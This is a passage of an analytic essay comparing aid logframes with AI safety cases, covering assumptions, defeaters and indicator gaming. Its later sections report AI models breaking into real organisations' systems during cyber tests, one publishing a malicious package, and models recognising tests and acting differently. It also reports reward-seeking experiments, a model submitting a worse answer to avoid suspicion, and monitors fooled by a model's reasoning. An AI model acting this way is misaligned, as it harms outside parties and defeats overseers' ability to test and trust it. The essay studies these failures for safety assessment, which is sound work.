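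Another change moved each assumption into the gap between two rows, which reminds planners that an assumption belongs to the link between two objectives, not to either objective alone. A third version, for evaluators, listed the original assumptions beside a column for recording what had since happened to them.

Gasper lists several further changes that others suggested over the next twenty-five years, including one from Wiggins and Shields, who surveyed logframe practice in 1995, and one from GTZ, the German government's technical cooperation agency.

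| Repair | Who used or proposed it | What it would do in the water project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a column for checking assumptions | USAID | Planners note that they will ask 100 families why they use the river |
| Put assumptions between the rows | USAID | "Families prefer the pumps" sits between the pumps and the clean water |
| Merge the indicator and data source columns | Norway's aid agency, GTZ and sometimes UNICEF | Planners have less to fill in before they reach the assumptions |
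| Put the assumptions column first | Gasper | Planners think about the river before they think about water tests |
| Give key assumptions their own indicators | GTZ | Staff check every three months whether the nearest shop has pump seals |
| Separate what the project can influence from what it can't | Wiggins and Shields | Spare parts go in one column and drought in another |

The last two look the most useful because they change what people do about an assumption as well as where they write it. If the project can influence the supply of spare parts, someone can ask why it isn't trying to do so.

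There is little evidence that any of these changes worked, partly because nobody seems to have compared logframes with and without them. USAID's changes were optional, and the complaint about casual analysis came ten years after the booklet. We can conclude only that offering people a better form was not enough.

Gasper expects more from people than from layout, and would give a motivated group the responsibility for checking assumptions and the access to do it. Social planners working with the British aid ministry did something like this in the 1990s. Engineers and economists had been able to brush them aside, but the assumptions column gave them an official place to ask how people would respond to a project. The column was useful to them because they already had questions to put in it. An anthropologist who knew about mothers-in-law in Bangladesh could have used it in the same way.

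### Whether theories of change did better

Theories of change are a good test of the layout explanation, because they have no columns and their guides treat assumptions as central. If the logframe's main problem was where it put assumptions, planners using theories of change should have handled them much better.

Several of the theory-of-change users Vogel interviewed said the ones they had seen were "superficial" and did not explore the deeper questions. Many trainers recommended having a facilitator to push the group further. Most interviewees also thought that if funders made theories of change compulsory, they would become paperwork, as the logframe had.

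Part of the trouble was that people disagreed about what an assumption is. Stein and Valters (2012), in *Understanding Theory of Change in International Development*, started with 246 documents and reviewed the 48 that contained guidance or substantial discussion. They found that writers used the word "assumption" unclearly: some treated assumptions as one part of a theory of change, while others said a theory of change *is* a set of assumptions. So when a guide tells planners to "make assumptions explicit", one team may list outside events, another may list its beliefs about human nature, and both will think they have followed the instruction.

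Morrow and Nkwake sort assumptions into several groups, including diagnostic assumptions about what is causing the problem, prescriptive assumptions about what response would suit it, and causal assumptions about how the response will produce the change. In the nutrition project, the planners assumed that bad feeding habits caused at least as much malnutrition as poverty did (diagnostic), that advice was therefore the right response (prescriptive), and that a mother who knew more would feed her child better (causal). A planner could fill in a logframe's assumptions column correctly and leave out all three, because none of them is an outside event like rain.

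Morrow and Nkwake compare 12 newer tools for making such assumptions explicit and report that none has become dominant. Their comparison covers the tools' form and function, which helps someone choose one, but it isn't evidence that programs planned with these tools turn out better. They also draw on Mitroff and Emshoff, who argued in 1979 that a committed supporter can find data in most organizations to justify almost any strategy. Mitroff and Emshoff's remedy was to bring in people with opposing views, who would notice what a supporter takes for granted.

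Two reviews of health programs counted how often published theories of change included assumptions. Breuer, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions*, found 62 papers, of which 44 showed or described the theory. Jones, Paterson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving child health service interventions through a Theory of Change*, made the same count for 38 studies of child health services, nearly all of them more recent.

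| Part of the theory of change | Breuer and colleagues (44 papers) | Jones and colleagues (38 studies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term change or outcomes | 40 (91%) | 38 (100%) |
| Context | 24 (55%) | 38 (100%) |
| Assumptions | 7 (16%) | 10 (26%) |
| Indicators | 4 (9%) | 9 (24%) |

A larger share of papers in the newer review included assumptions, but with so few papers the difference could easily be chance. Jones and colleagues included only studies that mentioned several typical parts of a theory of change, and assumptions counted as one of them, so their figure may be a little high. The two reviews also defined some of the parts differently.

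Neither review surveyed aid planning itself. More than three-quarters of the papers in the older one came from the United States and Britain, though 71% of the studies in the newer one took place in low- or middle-income countries. Both also covered only published work, and a team may have discussed its assumptions but cut them from the article to save space. Still, nearly all of the papers included the benefits their writers hoped for. Only two of the 62 papers in the older review reported using the assumptions to guide the evaluation.

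Writing an assumption down doesn't mean anyone has checked it. Romão, Setti and colleagues (2023) note in *Integration of evidence into Theory of Change frameworks in the healthcare sector* that teams usually rely on the views of the people involved and make limited use of published research and evaluations.

Nobody has compared logframes and theories of change from the same programs, so theories of change may have done somewhat better. But there is no sign of the large improvement we would expect if layout had been the main problem. Explanations that don't depend on layout, such as fear of what an honest analysis would find, fit these results better.

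### One assumption, rewritten

In the glossary of USAID's 1973 booklet, an irrigation project raises crop yields, and the higher yields lead to more exports if "price and market conditions are favorable". That condition is a good example of a vague assumption. The example below uses invented details to show one way to make it usable.

Suppose the crop is onions. The project builds half of its canals in year 1, and the irrigation department must decide in June of year 3 whether to pay for the other half. By then, farmers will have had two irrigated harvests, in years 2 and 3.

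The planners first have to work out who needs the price to be favorable. The onions will be exported only if farmers want to sell to exporters. It costs a farmer $220 to grow a ton of onions and $50 to sort them and truck them to the exporters' depot, and farmers say they would want at least $30 on top of that. So exporters have to pay at least $300 a ton. They also have to want enough onions to take the 4,000 tons a year that the first canals should add.

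Then the planners look at the records, as the logframe manual recommended for rainfall. The price was at least $300 in seven of the last ten seasons. That makes the assumption likely but not certain, so it belongs in the column. (Seven in ten may be too optimistic, because 4,000 extra tons could push the price down.)

The new version reads:

> In the harvests of years 2 and 3, exporters buy at least 4,000 tons of the project's onions, at an average of $300 a ton or more. The project's marketing officer reports both figures to the irrigation department by May 15 each year. If one harvest falls short, the department builds the remaining canals only for farmers who grow food for local markets. If both harvests fall short, it does not build them.

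The assumption now has a threshold, a date, an owner and a consequence. The owner is responsible only for reporting the price, because people are reluctant to put their name to something they can't control. The report goes to the department because the department can withhold the money.

The planners can also now estimate how often they will have to change the plan, which they couldn't do from the word "favorable". If each harvest has a 70% chance of meeting the threshold and the two are independent, both will meet it 49% of the time, one will fall short 42% of the time, and both will fall short 9% of the time. Prices often stay low for several years in a row, so the last figure could be higher, up to 30% if a bad year always followed a bad year. On the 70% figure, there is roughly an even chance that the project won't go as planned, so it would make sense to design the canals for local food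 crops from the start.

This is a lot of work for one cell, and it is worth doing only for the few assumptions that are both essential and doubtful. Some of the charities that Bakewell and Garbutt heard from had already produced frameworks with so many objectives and indicators that nobody could use them, and doing this much work on every assumption would have the same result.

A planner could still cheat by setting the threshold at $200, which the price might never fall below. The calculation behind the $300 should therefore stay next to the assumption, so that a reviewer can question the $220 or ask which farmers said they would settle for $30. The new version also doesn't cover "spoilage and other losses", which the booklet mentions as a separate reason why exports might disappoint. If a third of the onions rot at the port after the exporters have paid for them, the country will export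 far less than planned even though the assumption held.

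## How AI safety cases handle their assumptions

A reader can ask four questions about any assumption in an aid plan or an AI safety case: whether it is stated, whether anyone has tested it, whether anyone is monitoring it, and what people will do if it fails. A logframe has a column for assumptions, which at least shows the reader where to look. A safety case has no such column, so an assumption may appear in a numbered claim, a list of limitations, a definition or the instructions for a test.

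### Side claims and defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of an engineer who argues that a testing process is sound because the way of judging results and the procedure are sound, and the software under test is the real software. These reasons are enough only if nothing else could spoil the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby call this condition a "side claim", or sometimes an assumption, and they want evidence for it as for any other claim. Claim 7 in Anthropic's August report, that the threat modeling is sufficient, has the same role, because the eight pathways cover the risk only if there are no other important pathways.

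Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an author who has no evidence yet for a side claim use a placeholder that means "something missing here" until someone can replace it. An empty cell in a logframe is harder to interpret, because the planner may have looked for assumptions and found none, or may never have looked.

A defeater expresses the same doubt as an objection, often introduced by "unless". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) mentions the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater shows only that the evidence for the claim is too weak or doesn't bear on it. In the invented biological weapons case, a novice who succeeded with the model's help would rebut the main claim, while "the model held back during the trial"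 would undercut it. Undercutting defeaters are easier to overlook, because the test results look the same whether or not the defeater is true.

Bloomfield and Rushby's rules for defeaters are stricter than the rules for the assumptions column. The author has to show that the defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument so that the defeater no longer applies, or record it as a remaining doubt that someone has knowingly accepted. The killer-assumption test is similar, but planners who used it could leave out any condition they thought almost certain to hold, whereas a dismissed defeater stays on the record with the reason for dismissing it.

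### Assumptions in three documents

In November 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute published a template for arguing that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) starts from the ways a model could cause harm, chooses stand-in tasks for each, sets the conditions for testing, and connects the results to the main claim. The argument therefore assumes that the list of harms is complete enough, that the tasks are difficult in the right ways, and that the testers got the model to perform at its best. A developer who uses the template has to argue for these assumptions openly. Because the template isn't about a particular model, the developer also has to do all the testing and monitoring.

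The cyber inability template was soon out of date, and by 2026 nobody could honestly fill it in for some models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic began its cybersecurity tests three months after the template appeared, with a set of 40 hacking exercises. Its tests in 2026 included finding new vulnerabilities in software. By then, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

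The template's structure is still usable, but its main claim was bound to become outdated. A test of what a model can't do applies only to that model, with the tools it had at the time. Developers of the strongest models now have to argue that their safeguards prevent the harm. That argument assumes, among other things, that the safeguards are switched on.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that people may approve a safety case without understanding it, especially if they are in a hurry or an AI wrote parts of it. The researchers tried a remedy on a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the code. They examined the risk that the agent might scheme against the company, starting from a safety case that Google DeepMind published.

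One of their categories has no equivalent in a logframe, which has no place to record a condition known to be false. A "felicitous falsehood", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, is a simplification that everyone knows is false but that may be true enough for the decision. One example is treating the links in a results chain as independent. They rarely are, but the estimate may still be good enough to reject a hopeless plan. Whoever writes a safety case has to find such simplifications and explain why each is close enough to the truth.

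Barrett and colleagues also keep a table of defeaters, each marked open or closed. They raise three timing challenges to a claim about taking the system down: there is a delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, the model's capabilities may grow during the period the claim covers, and some of the code may already be in products the company has shipped, where switching off the agent won't remove it.

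The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and says whether it matters. They treat unease as a reason to look for a defeater. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of whether a decision-maker can explain, challenge and revise the argument, but had not yet tried them out. Their trial used a fictional company, so it also can't show whether an open defeater would delay a real launch. Marking a defeater as open matters only if people have agreed which open defeaters would block the decision.

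Claim 7 of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers real models, is easy to find but hard to test or monitor, because nobody knows what the warning signs of an unknown pathway would be. Anthropic could, however, record every incident that didn't fit any of the eight pathways. The break-ins during its own tests might belong in that record, because they harmed companies that had nothing to do with the tests, and that kind of harm is not obviously covered by the eight. The break-ins were far from catastrophic, so they don't refute Claim 7, but they are a reason to review the list of pathways.

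The misalignment section also has a list of four limitations, and each threatens a specific part of the argument:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes (Claim 1).
- Their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale (Claim 3.1, which relies on experience with earlier models).
- Evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes (Claim 3.4).
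- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected (Claim 4).

The list is candid, but its headings give no thresholds for the limitations. "More prevalent than we believe" would be easier to check if the company gave its estimate, such as "our models recognize at most 20% of our tests", and said what it would do if the figure turned out to be 40%. None of the four headings concerns Claim 7.

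| Assumptions | Stated? | Tested? | Monitored? | Tied to an action? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 cyber template | Yes, as part of the argument | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| 2026 paper on understanding | Yes, including known falsehoods | Only on paper, for a fictional company | Defeaters are marked open or closed | Partly, through the claim about taking the system down |
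| August 2026 report, Claim 7 | Yes, as a numbered claim | Only by trying to think of other pathways | At each new report | Hard to do without a known warning sign |
| August 2026 report, limitations | Yes, under four headings | Partly, by tests of covert skills and alignment | At each new report | No threshold in the headings |

Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so it should revisit these assumptions regularly. That is better than a logframe that nobody reopens, but an AI model can change a lot in six months.

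### Defeater Cards

Defeaters can be as empty as the assumption of "proper implementation" in a logframe. Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the published literature were basically of the form "Unless it doesn't work." After reviewing 46 papers, they drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and designed a card based on six questions. This is a shortened version of one of their examples, about a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight:

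| Question | What the card records |
| --- | --- |
| What is in doubt? | The claim that the drone reliably detects all nearby hazards in the air. When its sensors disagree, it can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". |
| Why does it matter? | The argument assumed that several sensors would make up for each other's mistakes. If they are badly calibrated, combining them makes shared errors worse. |
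| Who examined it? | People with expertise in safety assurance, machine perception and drone regulation |
| When does it happen? | In mixed visibility, such as glare or partial cloud. It appeared in 15% of 100 test missions. |
| Where does it apply? | The part of the system that combines the sensor readings, on daytime flights |
| How do people deal with it? | They limit how close to the sun the camera can point, but not all aircraft have this option. The drone may still miss another aircraft, so it needs cautious alerts and emergency procedures such as landing. |

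The "why" row is the most useful part of the card because it explains how the sensors, which counted as separate safeguards in the original argument, can fail together. A logframe would probably have listed "sensors function as intended", which doesn't help anyone find the problem.

The "when" row lists the conditions to watch for, but the card has no field for who must act or which decision would change if the problem got worse. The "who" row covers the people who examined the defeater. The drone card, which is marked "open", describes what the drone should do in an emergency but not who can ground the drones.

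Gohar and colleagues present two worked examples and have published twelve more cards, but they leave user studies to future work. There is no evidence yet that the cards lead to better decisions, and the same is true of the newer tools for finding assumptions in aid programs.

They also warn of "defeater hacking", which means leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including defeaters to make a safety case look stronger. One way is to list weak defeaters that are easy to dismiss. Imagine that the biological weapons case lists 20 defeaters and that the developer has closed 18. One of the 18 is "unless someone mislabeled the samples", which staff ruled out by checking the labels. The two still open are that the model may have held back and that the trial may have skipped the hardest step. Either could invalidate the case, but reporting "90% of defeaters resolved" would make it look strong.

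This changes only how the document looks, as rewording a killer assumption does. The cards could even make the padding more convincing, since twenty complete cards look more impressive than twenty lines of text.

For each defeater, a reviewer can ask how far confidence in the main claim would fall if the defeater were true. The mislabeled samples might lower it a little, while a model that held back would make the trial nearly worthless. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a "countercase", a safety case for the opposite of the main claim, which gives its author no reason to choose weak objections.

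### An assumption that failed

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can hack. The model typically has to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a made-up scenario. Staff run the tests without the usual safeguards of a released model to measure what the model itself can do. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. The August risk report lists "sandboxing in training and evaluations", meaning isolation from outside systems, among the company's measures for blocking harm.

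Anthropic assumed that the tests were isolated, and told the models in each prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false for some exercises from an outside company called Irregular. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the machines had a live connection. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic counted four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which models gained unauthorized access to real systems. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

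| Date in 2026 | How the failure came to light |
| --- | --- |
| January | The earliest known incident happens, and Anthropic doesn't notice. |
| April | The earliest of the other three happens, also unnoticed. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped from a test environment. |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts to review its old transcripts and stops all its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 24 | It has found three incidents. |
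| July 27 | It notifies Irregular and the affected organizations. The two it can reach had not noticed anything. |
| July 30 | It publishes its first account. |
| August | It finds the January incident while collecting transcripts for METR. |
| September 9 | It publishes a fuller account and withdraws part of the July explanation. |

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. An AI agent did the search and missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

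Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample for testing the search. If each incident had a 50% chance of being found, the search would still find all four one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew beforehand what those four looked like, so they may have been easier to find than a new one.

A simple check before the tests would have been much more informative. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. One measure they describe is:

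> weight = (chance if true − chance if false) ÷ (chance if true + chance if false)

Evidence that could appear only if the claim were true has a weight of 1, and evidence that is equally likely either way has a weight of 0. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer to use the idea without numbers, but invented ones show the difference here:

| Evidence that a test is isolated | Chance if it is isolated | Chance if it is connected | Weight |
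| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody reports a break-in | 100% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Staff try to reach the internet from every machine and fail | 99% | 2% | 0.96 |

If victims don't notice break-ins, months without a complaint are very weak evidence that none occurred. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests, and reading the transcripts more thoroughly.

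In its July explanation, Anthropic also assumed that the models had believed they were in a simulation. The models had attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that the systems were simulated, so the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

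By then, researchers had tested the explanation by changing the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarting it from points in the transcript. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model shown individual pieces of evidence without the earlier context were also much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now says that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in a way that favored continuing its task.

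Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realized that its target was real, although it carried on in most of the reruns. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model was pursuing a goal beyond its task or hiding what it had done.

The simulation story also caused a safeguard to fail. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. These monitors caught the other incidents, and newer ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behavior. But a monitor that relies on the model's account of its situation will tend to fail in the same cases as the model.

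Anthropic has since added tests for this behavior, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to say how they would behave on the real internet.

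The failure also affected the main conclusion. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited the cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute was a different kind of failure from Anthropic's four incidents, though they can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model took unauthorized actions. Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but the institute was relying on the model to behave well with the connection open.

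### Where the aid record repeats itself

AI developers are better than aid planners at stating their most important assumptions. Anthropic spends about nine pages on Claim 1, which gives critics such as thezvi much more to examine than an empty cell or a vague phrase in an aid plan would.

Anthropic's response to the failed assumption was also better than any in the aid record on logframes. It stopped the tests on the day it began its review, published the failure within about a week, kept searching, and retracted its explanation six weeks later. This is one company's response to one embarrassing failure, and other developers may respond differently to theirs.

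Assumptions about other people's work cause the same problem in AI safety as in aid programs, where a water project's logframe may treat the spare parts it needs as someone else's job. Irregular built the exercises and Anthropic wrote the prompts, so each could suppose that the other had dealt with the connection. Anthropic has now, in effect, taken ownership of that assumption. It says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, and it has set requirements that partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

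Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had a similar problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in their use that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic published its February risk report on its models and their safeguards during this gap. A safety case can rest on a false assumption that a filter is running, even if it includes excellent evidence that the filter works.

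The killer-assumption test would probably not have caught either problem, because most people would have been almost sure that a test environment built to be isolated was isolated, and that a filter the company had already deployed was running. The test works badly for conditions that seem certain only because nobody has checked them. If there is a 1% chance that a test environment has an open connection, and an incident would cost $1 million, a reliable check is worth up to $10,000. Trying to reach the internet from a few machines costs far less.

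## When indicators and test results stand in for the goal

A safety case with sound assumptions can still mislead readers if its tests don't measure what the main claim is about. Aid planners know this problem well, because a project can do well on its indicators but do little for its goal.

### Meeting the indicator and missing the objective

In the top row of the invented logframe for the water project, the indicator column contains "Clinic cases among under-fives fall by a third in three years". This combines an indicator, the number of clinic cases, with a target, a fall of a third in three years. Gasper finds that people often fail to distinguish the two, although a list of planning steps that Bakewell and Garbutt reprint has separate steps for choosing indicators and setting targets.

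The distinction between the target and the indicator matters because either can be wrong by itself. A one-third fall in clinic cases may be too easy to achieve. Clinic cases may be a poor measure of how many children are ill. If the clinic ran out of medicine, parents might stop bringing their children, and cases would fall even though just as many children were ill.

Gasper calls an excessive faith in indicators "indicator-itis" and lists seven dangers:

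| Danger | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Insisting on a number | A project tries to rebuild trust after a war, which standard indicators can't capture |
| Turning every indicator into a target | Staff keep to the original figure after its costs and benefits have changed |
| Measuring something the project barely affects | A project to improve workforce planning in Jamaica used national unemployment figures |
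| Treating a partial measure as the whole objective | One measure of an organization's capacity stands for all of it |
| Looking only at what the indicators cover | Evaluators overlook harmful side effects |
| Rewarding people for the indicator | Some police forces invented crimes and solved them on paper |
| Measuring for show | An agency reports figures in order to look accountable |

An indicator can also change what staff do even when no one cheats. One project for craftspeople counted how many had taken accounting courses and received loans, which gave staff a reason to supply courses and loans whether or not anyone wanted them. A better indicator, also from a real project, was that the craftspeople themselves propose at least 60% of the activities.

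The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2021* (2021) shows how common weak indicators are. The evaluators analyzed 707 objectives in 268 projects to see how projects measured whether they had strengthened institutions, such as ministries and city governments. For 7% of the objectives, there was no indicator. For 53%, the indicators covered only outputs or relied on anecdotes, such as the opinions of a few people whom nobody had chosen systematically. For 28%, the project measured only a possible consequence of stronger institutions, such as shorter travel times. About a third had a more direct measure, such as how long an agency took to process a license. (The categories overlap.)

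Projects that measured their results well did not get noticeably higher ratings. On a four-point scale, objectives with more direct measures averaged 2.7, those with indirect measures averaged 2.8, and those with weak evidence averaged 2.6.

The evaluators also checked 340 targets in projects whose objectives they had rated either very well or badly:

| Rating of the project's objectives | Targets met or exceeded |
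| --- | --- |
| All high | 97% |
| A mix of high and substantial | 70% |
| All modest or negligible | 47% |

So the worst projects still met nearly half of their targets. In some cases the indicator measured only activities, and in others the team had deliberately set an easy target or had weaker evidence than it thought. On the earlier 0-to-1 scale for weight of evidence, a met target scores (0.97 − 0.47) ÷ (0.97 + 0.47), or about 0.35. If a project is equally likely to belong to the best or the worst group, learning that it met one target raises the chance that it is one of the best from 50% to 67%. Even this overstates the value of the evidence, because evaluators base the ratings partly on the targets.

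### Tests that models have outgrown

The tests in an inability argument are usually easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably can't do the real task either. If the model passes, it may or may not be able to do the real task, and the result no longer supports the claim that it can't.

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Suppose four successive models solve 10, 25, 39 and 40 of a test's 40 tasks. The fourth looks barely better than the third, but it could be far more capable, because only one task was left to gain.

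Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the company's test of how well a version of the model without the usual refusals could run an online influence campaign. The model's score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the people the model had to influence were simulated.

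Both reasons are fair. But if a low score is taken as reassuring and a high score as inconclusive, no result can show danger. That is acceptable for a screening test, as long as someone follows up a high score with a better test or adds safeguards as if the danger were real.

Saturation has also weakened the evidence on whether models can automate AI research. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that most of the relevant tests were saturated, so this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that in August the company still rated this risk "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because its best tests had saturated.

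The survey probably would not have satisfied the World Bank's evaluators. Colleagues who use a model every day are better judges than a few people picked unsystematically, but their answers are still opinions about what the model can do.

Developers can write harder tests, but these may not stay useful for long either, as the cyber inability template showed. They can also measure the outcome they are worried about. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its research is significantly faster because of Claude, but not yet twice as fast. Research speed is closer to the real concern than any set of test tasks. But measuring it detects a capability only after staff have started using the model, and a safety case is supposed to be made before then.

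### Models that notice the test

Villagers don't usually change their behavior because of an indicator, which most of them have probably never heard of, but officials may, since their budgets and careers can depend on it. In the World Bank data, 27% of the original targets that projects "fully achieved" came out at exactly the planned number. The evaluators call this implausible, and it may be a sign that officials were responding to the indicators.

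An aid agency that distrusts an official's figures can send someone else to collect them, but a model may react to a test the same way no matter who runs it.

By October 2025, Anthropic had been using made-up scenarios to see whether its models would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. It did not publish the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that the scenarios were tests. Anthropic therefore did not trust the model's behavior in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a review of the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gave evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a main reason for doubting how much the alignment assessment could detect. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behavior that the assessment had missed.

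More recent models notice tests more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of the alignment audit, and a judge scored them. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

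cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how the choices changed, or by how much. A safety case needs that information more than it needs the 43%. A model that recognized every test and behaved the same everywhere would be no problem, while one that recognized only a few tests could be dangerous if those were the ones that mattered.

A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one sentence to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior.

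| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model seems to have improved by 46 percentage points with the sentence, but the improvement is 23 points without it. Telling the model it was being tested would therefore have made the progress look twice as large. Even 34% may be too low, since the model could sometimes have recognized the trap without being told. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative, and the table covers a single task.

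Evaluation awareness can make a clean result much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a clean result on a test that would catch a hidden problem nine times in ten lowered the problem's probability from 20% to about 2%. Now suppose that a model with the problem recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well on them. The test would then catch the problem only 18% of the time, and a clean result would lower its probability from 20% to 17%.

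As with safeguards, adding more tests helps little if they share a weakness. Twenty independent tests would have a 98% chance of catching the problem at least once, but twenty that all contain the same clue would have only about a 20% chance. A developer in this position needs different kinds of tests more than a larger number of them.

### Training a model to please its grader

In much of a model's training, the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which it has learned. This is the closest match in AI to Gasper's police forces, whose superiors wanted less crime but rewarded them for solved cases.

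Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. For each stage, they did the following:

1. They made two copies of the model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy got documents that implied the reverse.
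3. They gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 24% | 40% | 16 points |
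| Late | 9% | 87% | 78 points |

The two copies differed only in the documents they had learned from, so the difference in their behavior measures how much that behavior depended on the model's beliefs about the grader. If the researchers had instead stated the grader's preference in the prompt, the model might have disbelieved it or treated it as a test.

They found a similar average trend across 14 coding evaluations. The model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less. They also studied an OpenAI model deliberately trained to cheat for reward. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 points in the ordinary version and 86 points in the one trained to cheat.

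These results don't show how the models people use today behave, because the o3 versions had no safety training. The trend also varied between evaluations. In the early version, both sets of documents made the model break fewer promises, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much. The differences between the copies are therefore more informative than the rates.

Still, the results are a problem for safety cases, because alignment tests have graders too. A model that tries to satisfy graders should do well on those tests, so its score would be weak evidence of how it behaves when no grader is present or when the grader is easy to fool. If a model does badly and the developer trains it to do better, it may learn only to satisfy that grader.

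Pleasing a grader can mean scoring below the maximum. Højmark and colleagues mention a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Developers can test whether a model is gaming a measure by giving two copies of it opposite information about what is rewarded and comparing how they behave. Aid agencies can't run this test on people, for example to find out whether a police officer invents crimes because he believes it will earn him a promotion.

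### What developers offer in reply

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, describes how the company tried to keep its tests of Claude Mythos Preview informative.

| Method | What it found or improved | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor real work inside the company | The most worrying behavior of early versions appeared here, not in the tests | Ordinary work contains few extreme situations |
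| Suppress the model's internal signals that it is in a test | The model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little | There is no direct evidence that this would reliably expose a model that behaves well only in tests |
| Give the model real tools and copies of the company's own code | The tests probably look more like real work | Anthropic has not measured how much more, and did not suppress the internal signals in these tests |
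| Train a model to misbehave and see whether the audit catches it | The audit missed the most recent one | The planted problem may differ from a natural one |

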